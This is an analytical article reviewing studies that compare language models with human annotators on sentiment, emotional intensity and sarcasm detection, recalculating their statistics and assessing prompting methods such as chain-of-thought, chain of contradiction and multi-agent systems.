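Two researchers also decided which label they agreed with for each of the 457 phrases. They agreed with GPT-4o on 203 (44%). They agreed with it on 71% of the phrases where its label was more positive than the human raters' label, and on 18% of those where its label was more negative. Overall, they preferred the more positive label for about three-quarters of the phrases.

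Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the phrases. They included phrases with positive human labels only if the score was at least 0.8, but phrases with negative labels could be close to neutral. A label is easier to overrule when the human raters barely leaned that way. Of the 21 negative phrases the paper lists that GPT-4o called positive, 14 have scores between 0.36 and 0.41. Four have a score of 0.41, which should have made them neutral under the researchers' cut-offs.

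Messerschmidt and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o did better than the human raters on contextual phrases and worse on linguistic ones. The totals appear to support this, but the two directions of disagreement do not:

| Researchers sided with GPT-4o | GPT-4o positive, people negative | GPT-4o negative, people positive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 82 of 118 (69.5%) | 10 of 57 (17.5%) | 92 of 175 (52.6%) |
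| Linguistic | 79 of 109 (72.5%) | 32 of 173 (18.5%) | 111 of 282 (39.4%) |

Whether GPT-4o had called a phrase negative or positive, the researchers sided with it slightly more often on the linguistic phrases. Its total there was still lower because it had called most of those phrases negative, and the researchers rarely agreed with its negative labels. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. These figures are therefore not evidence that GPT-4o handles context better than difficult language.

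### Did GPT-4o rely on surface words?

Messerschmidt and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o relied heavily on surface cues, such as individual positive words, and missed the meaning of the whole phrase. One of their examples begins "Go rent 'Shakes The Clown', a much funnier film", and later mentions an "equally great" performance by Robin Williams. Human readers gave the phrase a score of 0.27, but GPT-4o labelled it positive. The researchers think it reacted to "funnier" and "great", although the praise is for a different film.

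GPT-4o gave the more positive rating in 34 of the 38 reversals where the phrase sends the reader to another film, book or game. This is weaker evidence for this explanation than it may seem, because telling people to watch something else is nearly always a criticism of the film under review. If human raters label nearly all such phrases negative, then GPT-4o must have answered "positive" in nearly all the reversals, whatever the cause.

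Another possible explanation for the *Shakes the Clown* answer is that the prompt didn't say the text came from a review of a different film. Taken alone, the phrase warmly recommends *Shakes the Clown*, so GPT-4o may have understood the phrase but judged the wrong film.

Some of the other examples count against the surface-word explanation. GPT-4o called the stomach line positive despite "pain" and "grumbling", and the awards line negative despite "win" and "awards". It also called "Never seems hopelessly juvenile" positive despite the negative words "hopelessly" and "juvenile". Human readers scored that phrase 0.41, so GPT-4o may have rated it too positively. As Socher and colleagues point out, calling a movie "not terrible" doesn't mean it was good. But if GPT-4o was wrong here, it gave "never" too much weight rather than ignoring it.

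GPT-4o was therefore not just adding up positive and negative words. It may still give strong words too much weight when a phrase has a difficult structure, and familiar expressions may matter more than single words. "Scores a direct hit" usually describes success, and "going to win any academy awards" usually follows a "not". GPT-4o would give both answers, the first probably wrong and the second probably right, if it relied on how people normally use such expressions.

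To test the surface-word explanation, a researcher would have to change the words while keeping the meaning, for example by replacing "a much funnier film" with "a much less dreary film", and see whether GPT-4o's label changed. Messerschmidt and colleagues did not run such a test. Their prompt asked for a justification every time, but they quote none of the justifications. In one case they attribute GPT-4o's positive answer to the verb "enjoy", which appears in their paraphrase but not in the phrase they print, which describes a young audience as "perfectly happy".

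The researchers' explanation of the human ratings is speculative too. It uses psychologist Ira Roseman's theory that emotions depend on how a person interprets an event, for instance whether it helps or hinders their goals. For the phrase about the young audience, the researchers suggest that adult raters gave a negative score because the fun was not meant for them. Nobody asked the raters why, and a simpler explanation is that they noticed the word "sloppy".

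### Fragments, human raters and training data

At most 11,855 of the 150,000 texts, or 8%, are whole sentences and the rest are fragments, although Messerschmidt and colleagues call them all sentences. Human raters gave "Like life on an island" 0.37 and GPT-4o labeled it "positive", and there is no way to tell which rating was right without the rest of the sentence. The researchers say that many of the 103 "other linguistic" phrases are short and leave room for speculation. Missing words may therefore explain more of the reversals than sarcasm does, although nobody counted such cases.

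The fragments also overlap. Each sentence contributed about 13 texts on average, and the longer ones often contain most of the sentence's words. One difficult sentence can therefore produce several reversals, so the 457 phrases probably represent fewer than 457 separate problems.

A rough comparison also suggests that the fragments made the task harder. GPT-4o's macro-F1, calculated from the table of labels, is 0.71. In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025), the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.79 on reviews from the treebank and a second dataset, also with three classes. Because the models and texts differed, the comparison doesn't show that fragments caused the gap.

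The human ratings also have weaknesses. The instructions described the task as highly subjective and mentioned only minimal checks that people were paying attention. The scores also record readers' impressions, which can differ from the reviewer's verdict. Socher and colleagues cite an excerpt that begins "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying", which Rotten Tomatoes had classed as favourable because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. A model that called the excerpt negative would describe its wording correctly but, by the website's standard, misjudge the reviewer's verdict.

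Messerschmidt and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o had probably seen the treebank in training. The phrases and their scores have been public for years. If GPT-4o had memorised some of the scores, its 71% agreement with the human raters would be higher than its agreement on new texts. A few of the disagreements could come from memorised reviews, though not from memorised scores. For example, if GPT-4o had seen the full sentence behind "Going to win any academy awards", it may have labelled that sentence instead of the fragment in the prompt.

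## A hundred sentences rated by 33 people and eight model set-ups

Most human scores in the treebank come from only three people, too few to show how much readers in general disagree. In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to rate the same hundred sentences and compared their ratings with those of seven language models. The people agreed with one another almost perfectly about sentiment but poorly about sarcasm, and so did the models. Later papers have cited the sarcasm result as a weakness of the models without mentioning that people also disagreed.

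### The sentences and the raters

There were 25 sentences each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Bojić and colleagues wrote them, adapting some from existing datasets such as the treebank. Raters scored each sentence from 1 to 5 only for its assigned quality. For the sarcasm sentences, 1 meant "not sarcastic" and 5 meant "overly sarcastic". Nobody rated the sentiment of those sentences, so the study can't show whether sarcasm misleads a model about polarity.

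The 33 raters belonged to a European research network that studies how people express opinions, and most had a PhD. They rated the sentences at a meeting in Salamanca in June 2024. All were proficient in English, but they worked in 18 countries, of which only the United Kingdom and Ireland are mainly English-speaking.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral 8×7B. The eighth set-up was GPT-4o again, with a longer prompt that told it to act as two graders and then as a judge who decided the final score. Each set-up rated all the sentences three times over three days in August 2024. That makes 2,400 ratings, although the paper gives the total as 19,200.

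### How Krippendorff's alpha works

Bojić and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For scores on a numerical scale, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same sentence. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two ratings in the data, whichever sentences they belong to.

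So alpha depends on how varied the sentences are. In the next table, two invented raters score two sets of five sentences. In each set they agree on three sentences and differ by one point on the other two.

| Set | Rater A | Rater B | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied sentences | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.40 | 3.56 | 0.89 |
| Similar sentences | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

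The ten ratings in the second set are six 4s and four 5s. They form 45 pairs, and 24 of those combine a 4 with a 5, so $D_e$ is 24/45, or 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.40/0.53, or 0.25. The raters are exactly as close to each other as in the first set, but alpha is lower because much less disagreement is expected by chance.

Quarfoot and Levine (2016) give a more extreme example in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* Three imaginary teams estimate the experience of seven pilots each. The first team's pilots are almost all beginners, and its members disagree about one of them. The second team's pilots are a mixture, and its members disagree about all seven, yet its alpha is the highest of the three and the first team's is the lowest. Quarfoot and Levine recommend other measures, including the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which assumes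 that chance would produce every point on the scale equally often. Calculated with squared differences, this coefficient is 0.90 for both sets in the table above.

Alpha has some merit here, though. Krippendorff treats a value of 0 as a sign that raters may be unable to tell the items apart, and a list of 4s and 5s is poor evidence that they can. A low alpha may mean that people read the sentences differently, or that the sentences were too alike to test the raters.

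### How much people and models disagreed

The next table gives the alphas for both groups. The last two columns are rough estimates, in points on the five-point scale, of how far apart two ratings of the same sentence typically were. Each estimate is the square root of $(1 - \alpha)D_e$, with $D_e$ approximated as twice the squared standard deviation of the ratings. The paper doesn't specify how its alphas weight larger and smaller gaps between ratings, so the estimates assume squared differences.

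| Quality | Alpha, people | Alpha, models | Typical gap, people | Typical gap, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and discard data below 0.667. By that rule, the people's ratings are usable only for sentiment, while the models' ratings are usable for everything except sarcasm. Sarcasm has by far the lowest alpha in both groups.

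Measured in points on the rating scale, disagreement about sarcasm looks much less exceptional. People disagreed slightly less about sarcasm than about political leaning, and only a little more than about emotional intensity. Sarcasm's alpha is so much lower mainly because its ratings cluster towards the top of the scale. People's sarcasm ratings had a mean of 3.75 and a standard deviation of 1.07, compared with standard deviations of 1.44 to 1.60 for the other three qualities.

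People still disagreed about sarcasm. Two of their sarcasm ratings typically differed by 1.3 points when they were for the same sentence, compared with 1.5 points when picked at random from the whole set, so knowing which sentence a person had read was little help in predicting the score. Some of this disagreement comes from how raters used the scale, since some gave higher ratings than others to the whole set. By a rough calculation, that accounts for a quarter of the disagreement among the people and about half of it among the models.

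Some of the sentences were also ambiguous, although Bojić and colleagues intended them to be clear without further context. They give "You've really outdone yourself this time" as an example of the most sarcastic kind, but it would be sincere praise if said to a friend who had just served a superb dinner. One person could sensibly rate it 1 and another 5, and there is no real writer to ask what it meant.

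### Llama's narrow range of sarcasm scores

Llama's sarcasm ratings had a mean of 4.11 and a standard deviation of only 0.31. If these figures cover all 75 of its ratings, the only whole-number ratings that fit are 67 fours and eight fives. Llama would then have given at least a 4 to every sentence it rated, including at least one sincere sentence, which begins "I'm delighted with the new features in the app".

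This is one of the few places where the published figures show what looks like a plain mistake, and Llama wasn't the only model to make it. With either prompt, the spread of GPT-4o's ratings is too narrow for it to have given any sentence a 1 in all three runs. Perhaps asking a model to rate sarcasm encourages it to find some. The same could be true of people, whose mean rating of 3.75 is high for a set meant to cover the whole scale, but the researchers may have written few sincere sentences.

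The alpha of 0.25 measures how much the models agreed with one another, not whether they agreed with the people, so it could not have shown Llama's mistake. Alpha would be just as high if every model swapped the sincere and sarcastic labels as it would be if every model labelled all the sentences correctly.

Bojić and colleagues could have tested that agreement directly by comparing each model's score for a sentence with the people's average score for it. Even noisy ratings can give a usable average if there are enough of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how much averaging improves reliability, gives a reliability of about 0.92 for 33 raters with an agreement of 0.25. The paper instead compares averages over all 25 sentences, which can match even when the scores for individual sentences don't.

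### Differences between models and between runs

The last column of the next table shows how consistent each set-up's sarcasm ratings were across its three runs. It gives the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between sentences. A value of 1 means the set-up gave each sentence the same rating in every run.

| Rater | Mean intensity | Mean sarcasm | Standard deviation, sarcasm | Repeat-run consistency, sarcasm |
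|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.44 | 3.75 | 1.07 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 0.74 | 0.837 |
| GPT-4 | 3.43 | 4.36 | 0.80 | 0.299 |
| GPT-4o | 3.24 | 4.07 | 0.53 | 0.697 |
| GPT-4o, graders and judge | 3.05 | 4.08 | 0.59 | 0.394 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.28 | 4.04 | 0.78 | 0.737 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.07 | 3.19 | 1.15 | −0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.39 | 4.11 | 0.31 | 0.650 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 3.07 | 3.95 | 0.63 | 0.767 |

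Every set-up scored at least 0.990 for consistency on sentiment and at least 0.966 on emotional intensity. Scores for political leaning were similar, except for Gemini's −0.412. A preprint of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models Against Human Annotators in Latent Content Analysis* (2025), claimed excellent consistency over time in all four qualities, and the journal version limits this claim to "most" models. Even that is too strong, because the researchers call only values above 0.9 excellent, and no set-up scored that high on sarcasm.

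The intraclass correlation has the same weakness as alpha. Llama's 0.650 is lower than GPT-3.5's 0.837, but Llama gave nearly every sentence a 4, so its ratings probably moved less between runs. Clustering can't explain Gemini's near-zero value, because its ratings were the most spread out. Its score for a sentence in one run didn't predict its score in the next. Gemini was almost perfectly repeatable on sentiment, so this odd result suggests an error in the data, such as answers recorded in the wrong order, though the paper doesn't discuss that possibility.

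GPT-4 rated the sarcasm sentences 0.61 points higher than the people did. Bojić and colleagues suggest that some models may overestimate sarcasm, but the people's average is not necessarily the right answer. If a few people missed the sarcasm in an obviously sarcastic sentence and rated it 1, they would lower the average, and a model that rated it 5 would seem too high. Bojić and colleagues also describe GPT-4 as "performing better" than GPT-3.5 on sarcasm, with a difference just short of statistical significance. However, that test only compared the size of the two models' ratings, and GPT-4's higher ratings were further from the people's average than GPT-3.5's.

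### People rated emotional intensity higher

People and models differed most clearly in their ratings of emotional intensity. The mean rating was 3.44 for people and 3.19 for models. Every set-up had a lower mean than people did, although GPT-4's was almost the same at 3.43.

The researchers call this a large effect. They divided the gap of 0.25 points by the spread of the raters' personal averages, which is small because each average covers 25 sentences. The ratings themselves had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the gap is less than a fifth of that. The gap is also only slightly larger than the 0.19-point drop in GPT-4o's mean, from 3.24 to 3.05, when it was prompted to play graders and a judge. The significance test (p < 0.001) treated the 24 model runs as separate raters, although the three runs of the same model were nearly identical.

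GPT-4's average rating nearly matched the people's, but it could still have rated weak sentences too high and strong ones too low. A severe version of this pattern is unlikely, because its standard deviation was also close to theirs, at 1.42 against 1.44. The other models' averages don't show whether they rated every sentence slightly lower or compressed the scale by rating only the most intense sentences lower. On the sentiment sentences, the models' scores were slightly more spread out than the people's.

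Emotional intensity in this study also differs somewhat from the intensity of a sentiment. One of the strongest examples is "In an outburst of euphoria, he shouted and danced around, his joy uncontainable." It describes someone's joy without praising or criticising anything. A model could underrate the emotion in this sentence and still judge accurately how much a reviewer hated a film.

*Predicting Emotion Intensity in Polish Political Texts* (2024) compares model and human ratings text by text, a comparison missing here. When the prompt included two examples, GPT-3.5's scores correlated with people's at 0.79 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and 0.53 for arousal (how agitated or calm it is). So this model also matched people's ratings less closely on arousal, which is closer to intensity, than on valence, which is closer to polarity, at least in Polish.

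### How later papers cite the sarcasm result

Messerschmidt and colleagues cite the study as an error analysis showing that language models "consistently misinterpret sarcasm or irony". But the study contains no error analysis and did not score the sarcasm ratings against correct answers. Song and colleagues mention a study, apparently this one, in which GPT-4 performed at roughly human level on sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance but had trouble with sarcasm. They leave out that the human raters had the same alpha.

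The mistake starts in the original paper. Its abstract correctly reports that both groups struggled with sarcasm, but in the conclusion Bojić and colleagues use the low agreement as evidence that the models did not fully match human analysis. Their own comparison found no significant difference between the groups' average sarcasm ratings (3.75 for people and 3.89 for models).

On sentiment, people and models had the same alpha, 0.95, and the models' figure covered all eight set-ups, not just GPT-4. This result, too, has been overstated. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that the study found GPT-4 more reliable than people on political stance and sentiment.

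### Made-up sentences and models from 2024

The high agreement on sentiment is probably due largely to the choice of sentences. "I hate everything about this product" leaves little room for interpretation, and real reviews are often less direct. The researchers also wrote sentences ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, which raises alpha for the same reason that clustering lowers it. An alpha of 0.95 on these 25 sentences is therefore a poor guide to how well people or models would agree on ordinary posts.

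The sarcasm sentences are stock examples too. One of them, meant to be moderately sarcastic, is "Oh great, another meeting. Just what I needed." The models' training data probably contains many versions of this joke, so they may recognise it more easily than sarcasm that depends on a particular event or friendship. With only 25 sentences, a few odd ones can change the result considerably.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may err differently on emotion. *Granularity paradox* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared GPT-5 with five people on 2,848 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. GPT-5 tended to find emotion in posts that the people considered neutral, and to label sadness as fear or anger, which are more agitated emotions. These errors are nearly the opposite of rating emotion too low. But Zhang and Chen asked for the type of emotion rather than its strength, so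 their results don't show how GPT-5 would have scored the sentences from Salamanca.

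## Sarcasm detection benchmarks and the effect of prompting

The study of 33 raters measured agreement about sarcasm, whereas sarcasm benchmarks measure accuracy against a gold label for each text. In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested eleven language models on six such benchmarks. They concluded that the models did worse than fine-tuned classifiers and that chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores. They thought the prompting lowered scores because people grasp sarcasm as a whole rather than step by step. Their tables support both conclusions less firmly than the paper suggests.

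### The six datasets

Eight of the eleven were small open models. The other three were ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, all long out of date. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the scores of a model that labeled almost every text sarcastic.

| Dataset | Texts | Test texts | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAC-V1 | Posts from online debates | 417 | 59% |
| IAC-V2 | A larger collection of the same kind | 1,481 | 50% |
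| Ghosh | Tweets, labelled by whether the writer added a tag such as #sarcasm | 2,000 | 50% |
| iSarcasmEval | Short texts, labelled by the people who wrote them | 299 | 13% |
| Riloff | Tweets with and without #sarcasm, which annotators labelled after the tag was gone | 113 | 9% |
| SemEval 2018 | Tweets found through #irony, #sarcasm and #not, then labelled by hand | 784 | 40% |

SemEval 2018 is the irony competition whose tweets also appeared among ChatGPT's thirteen tasks.

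The researchers prompted each model in three ways. The zero-shot prompt asked only for a label. The second prompt added two labelled examples, one sarcastic and one not, which a program picked from the training data for their similarity to the test text. The third used chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of these models on every dataset with every prompt. The best fine-tuned models were RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, and a RoBERTa variant that handles literal and implied sentiment separately.

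| Dataset | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, two examples | GPT-4, chain-of-thought | Always "sarcastic" | GPT-4, two examples, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAC-V1 | 69.9 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 75 | 72 |
| IAC-V2 | 81.7 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 75.4 | 67 | 74 |
| Ghosh | 81.3 | 82.2 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 67 | 84 |
| iSarcasmEval | 64.0 | 39.8 | 52.3 | 39.3 | 23 | 70 |
| Riloff | 69.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 16 | 60 |
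| SemEval 2018 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 80.4 | 75.7 | 57 | 81 |

The last two columns are calculations from the published figures. The others are F1 scores as the paper gives them, multiplied by 100.

### Two kinds of F1 in one table

Zhang, Zou and colleagues describe their scores as macro-F1, but the language models' scores are the F1 for the sarcastic class alone, like ChatGPT's irony score. On IAC-V1, a small model called Qwen 1.5 scored 74.4, above RoBERTa's 69.9, by labeling nearly every post sarcastic.

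Riloff has the opposite problem, because only ten of its test tweets are sarcastic. GPT-4 found all ten without any examples in its prompt, but it also flagged 40 sincere tweets as sarcastic, so its precision was 20% and its F1 was 33.3.

The fine-tuned models' scores seem to be a mixture of averages over both classes and scores for the sarcastic class alone. For the two debate datasets, their recall is almost identical to their accuracy, which is typical of averages over both classes. RoBERTa's figures for Riloff can't be scores for the sarcastic class on these 113 tweets, because its precision and recall would then imply an accuracy of 94%, and the paper gives 84%. Its SemEval figures do fit the sarcastic class.

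The last column gives a fairer comparison by using macro-F1 for GPT-4 as well. By that measure, GPT-4 with two examples is ahead on four datasets and behind on IAC-V2 and Riloff. Its lead on iSarcasmEval is doubtful, because the fine-tuned models' published accuracy on that dataset is at most 79.5%, while a program that always answers "not sarcastic" would get 87%. Still, "language models underperform" is too simple a summary, even for GPT-4 Turbo.

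The paper also gets the direction of GPT-4's errors wrong. It says that GPT-4 tended to answer "not sarcastic" in the zero-shot setting and recognised only 46% of the sarcastic texts in IAC-V1 and 38% in iSarcasmEval. According to the score table, GPT-4 recognised 85% and 90%. The lower figures match the share of sincere texts that it labelled sarcastic. GPT-4 labelled too many texts sarcastic, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did with the irony tweets.

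### Did reasoning make the models worse?

GPT-4's average F1 fell from 68.4 with two examples in the prompt to 64.7 with chain-of-thought prompting. Zhang, Zou and colleagues attribute this to sarcasm detection being holistic and intuitive, unlike the mathematical problems on which chain-of-thought prompting does well. They illustrate this with the fact that Alice may love Bob and Bob may love Claire without Alice liking Claire. But the example shows only that love isn't transitive, which a person can work out in steps and which isn't specific to sarcasm.

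Chain-of-thought prompting also had mixed effects, lowering average F1 for seven models and raising it for the other four compared with the two-example prompt. One of the paper's examples of harm is Qwen 2, whose F1 fell from 53.1 to 39.7 even though its average accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. The F1 score covered only the sarcastic class, and it fell because Qwen 2 stopped labeling most texts as sarcastic.

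GPT-4's decline was real, since its average accuracy also fell, from 77% to 72%. That is about its accuracy with no examples, so the reasoning seems to have cancelled out the gain from the examples.

The paper briefly offers another explanation, that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting doesn't direct the model to the contrast between a sentence's literal meaning and what the writer intends. If that is the cause, the remedy is to use better reasoning steps rather than fewer of them.

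### Four procedures for one message

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to answer the question directly in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* Two of them also worked on SarcasmBench, so the papers are not independent. The team devised four procedures, two that work in steps and two that are meant not to. "Oh great, another meeting" can serve as the example for all four.

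*Chain of contradiction* uses three prompts in a fixed order. The model first identifies the surface sentiment, which is positive because of "great". It then works out what the writer really means, taking account of style, punctuation and common sense, and a sensible answer is that the writer is fed up. Finally, it checks whether the two match. They don't, so the label is "sarcastic".

*Graph of cues* lets the model choose which of ten cues to use and in what order. The cues include keywords, punctuation, topic, common knowledge and emotional words. The model might start with the keyword "great". It is then prompted to judge whether this is enough for 95% confidence. If not, the model votes for the most useful remaining cue, perhaps common knowledge about meetings, and judges its confidence again.

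*Bagging of cues* draws several random sets from the same ten cues. One set might contain punctuation and topic, and another might contain keywords and common knowledge. The model judges the message independently with each set, and the majority judgement becomes the final answer.

*Tensor of cues* works on the model's internal numbers. The model lists linguistic, contextual and emotional cues in three separate answers, and a program turns each answer into vectors, or lists of numbers. It then multiplies them together in every combination. If each vector held a single number, $a$, $b$ or $c$, the calculation would be

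$$\begin{bmatrix} a \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \otimes \begin{bmatrix} b \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \otimes \begin{bmatrix} c \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \rightarrow abc,\ ab,\ ac,\ bc,\ a,\ b,\ c,\ 1$$

The added 1s keep each cue and each pair of cues in the result, along with the product of all three. The program puts this result in front of a prompt that asks for yes or no. The method needs access to the model's internals, so the researchers could use it only on the two open models. It also needs training on labelled examples, although the language model stays unchanged.

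The next table gives the average macro-F1 on IAC-V1, IAC-V2, SemEval 2018 and MUStARD, which consists of television dialogue. Tree of thought is an older method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning.

| Prompt | Works in steps | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | – | 67.8 | 73.3 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | Yes | 55.7 | 72.6 | 44.9 | 42.1 |
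| Tree of thought | Yes | 67.9 | 64.3 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Chain of contradiction | Yes | 70.7 | 74.7 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
| Graph of cues | Yes | 67.0 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Bagging of cues | No | 66.8 | 70.3 | 59.9 | 43.9 |
| Tensor of cues | No | – | – | 65.2 | 68.4 |

Yao and colleagues admit that the comparison gives no clear answer, but they lean towards the view that sarcasm is non-sequential because tensor of cues did so well on the small models. This is weak support, since tensor of cues was the only procedure that involved training on labelled data, which alone could account for a large gain. The remaining evidence is that bagging of cues beat graph of cues by 5 points on Llama and by almost nothing on Qwen. Random guessing would score about 50, so most of the small models' results are too poor to show much about how anyone detects sarcasm.

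Chain of contradiction, a strictly sequential procedure, was the best prompt on the two strong models. GPT-4o lost 12 points with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting but gained 3 with chain of contradiction, so the content of the steps mattered more than whether the prompt used steps at all. This fits the explanation that SarcasmBench mentions only briefly.

The researchers ask whether *human* sarcasm detection proceeds in steps, but they can't determine that by prompting language models and scoring the results. People might recognise sarcasm instantly while a model does better by writing out an analysis, or the other way round.

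The gains from these procedures also depend on how accurate the model is when asked directly, and GPT-4o's accuracy was oddly low. It got 64.0% of the SemEval tweets right, whereas the older GPT-4 Turbo got 76.1% in SarcasmBench, with a simple prompt and a test set of the same size. That 12.1-point difference is larger than any gain GPT-4o made on those tweets with the new procedures.

### A prompt with six questions

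Lee, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*, took their steps from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people mean beyond the literal words. Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt asks for a summary of the text and then for answers to six questions. For "Oh great, another meeting", good answers would look like this:

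| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What do the words imply? | There are too many meetings |
| What do they take for granted? | There have been meetings before this one |
| What does the speaker want? | Sympathy from a friend |
| Is the tone positive or negative? | Positive |
| Is the speaker pretending? | Yes, to be pleased |
| How do the literal and implied meanings differ? | One welcomes the meeting and the other complains about it |

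The second prompt gives the model its own analysis, asks it to reconsider and then asks for a label. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | SemEval 2018, direct | SemEval 2018, six questions | MUStARD, direct | MUStARD, six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 86.7 | 67.2 | 79.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.1 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3-8B | 49.4 | 78.2 | 54.6 | 53.5 |

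GPT-4o's gain of almost 23 points may partly reflect other differences between two experiments, because Lee and colleagues copied the direct-prompt scores from Yao and colleagues, whose code was not yet public. A gain that large from prompting alone would be hard to reconcile with the idea that analysis gets in the way of sarcasm detection. If GPT-4o had started from GPT-4 Turbo's 76.1%, the gain would be about 11 points.

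The method didn't help everywhere. On the television dialogue, Claude and Llama did slightly worse with it than with a direct prompt. The paper also says that the method struggled most on a third dataset, Sarcasm Corpus V1, but gives no scores for it. (The macro-F1 scores are unreliable as well. GPT-4o's 83.2 on SemEval is lower than its accuracy allows on the standard test tweets.)

### Seven types of sarcasm

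Yes-or-no labels don't require a model to know what kind of sarcasm it has found. Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*, sorted the sarcastic lines in MUStARD into seven types:

| Type | Example from the paper |
|---|---|
| Self-deprecating | "Oh yeah, I'm a genius — I only failed twice!" |
| Brooding | "Sure, I'd love to stay late again — who needs weekends?" |
| Deadpan | "That's just the best news I've heard all day." |
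| Polite | "Wow, what an interesting outfit you've chosen." |
| Obnoxious | "Nice driving! Did you get your license in a cereal box?" |
| Raging | "Of course! I love being yelled at in meetings!" |
| Manic | "This is AMAZING! Who needs food or sleep anyway?!" |

Four annotators labelled each line, and a fifth later repeated the work. The fifth's labels had a macro-F1 of 0.67 against the others' consensus, so the types are hard for people too. The best model result was much lower, at 0.37, from Gemini 2.5 when prompted to identify the emotion of the situation, then the emotion of the line, and then whether they clash.

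Chain-of-thought prompting gave the best accuracy for four of the five models, but the detailed results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that this is not a point in the method's favour. About half of the 690 lines are not sarcastic (351, calculated from the published percentages).

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chain-of-thought | Emotion prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sarcastic lines right | 320 of 351 | 233 of 351 |
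| Sarcastic lines given the right type | 74 of 339 | 128 of 339 |
| Overall accuracy | 57.1% | 52.3% |

With chain-of-thought prompting, Claude was better at recognizing sincere lines as not sarcastic but much worse at identifying the type of sarcasm in sarcastic ones. A program that always answered "not sarcastic" would score 50.9%, higher than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 with a zero-shot prompt. When the models mislabeled sarcastic lines, they often chose "deadpan", the most common of the seven types.

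Scores with chain-of-thought prompting fell in SarcasmBench and rose on *Sarc7*, partly because of the measure each used. The SarcasmBench measure favoured models that labelled text as sarcastic too readily, while accuracy on *Sarc7* favours models that label it as not sarcastic.

### Retrieval and several agents

Some newer systems divide the work among several prompts and call each one an agent. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAM-SD*, built one with GPT-4o that has four stages. Given "Oh great, another meeting", it would

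1. find the three most similar sarcastic texts and the three most similar sincere ones in a labelled collection, and have GPT-4o write a short explanation of each label;
2. choose one of three plans, for sarcasm that violates an expectation, for sarcasm that needs outside knowledge, or for simple irony;
3. run the agents in that plan, one of which might analyse the literal meaning while another looks for exaggeration;
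4. combine their findings and give a probability that the text is sarcastic, with an explanation.

Its average macro-F1 was 77.7 on the four datasets that Yao and colleagues used, compared with 67.8 for a direct prompt and 70.7 for chain of contradiction. The paper describes all its language-model methods as zero-shot, even though this one looks up labelled examples. Most of the gain did not depend on those examples, since the average was still 75.1 without the retrieval stage. Another multi-agent system, CAF-I, scored 76.3, so the particular design may not matter very much.

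Zhou and colleagues don't compare *RAM-SD* with Lee and colleagues' six questions, but both teams used GPT-4o. On SemEval the accuracies are almost the same, 86.3% for *RAM-SD* and 86.7% for the six questions. On MUStARD the simpler six questions score 79.4% and *RAM-SD* 69.4%. The teams may have used different test portions and settings, but these figures give little reason to prefer the more elaborate system.

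Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, turn the contrast behind chain of contradiction into a calculation. One agent scores the literal sentiment, $M$, from −1 to 1. Another imagines a situation in which someone might write the text, and a third estimates how people would normally feel in that situation, $E$. Their basic definition calls a text sarcastic if

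$$\operatorname{sgn}(M) \neq \operatorname{sgn}(E)$$

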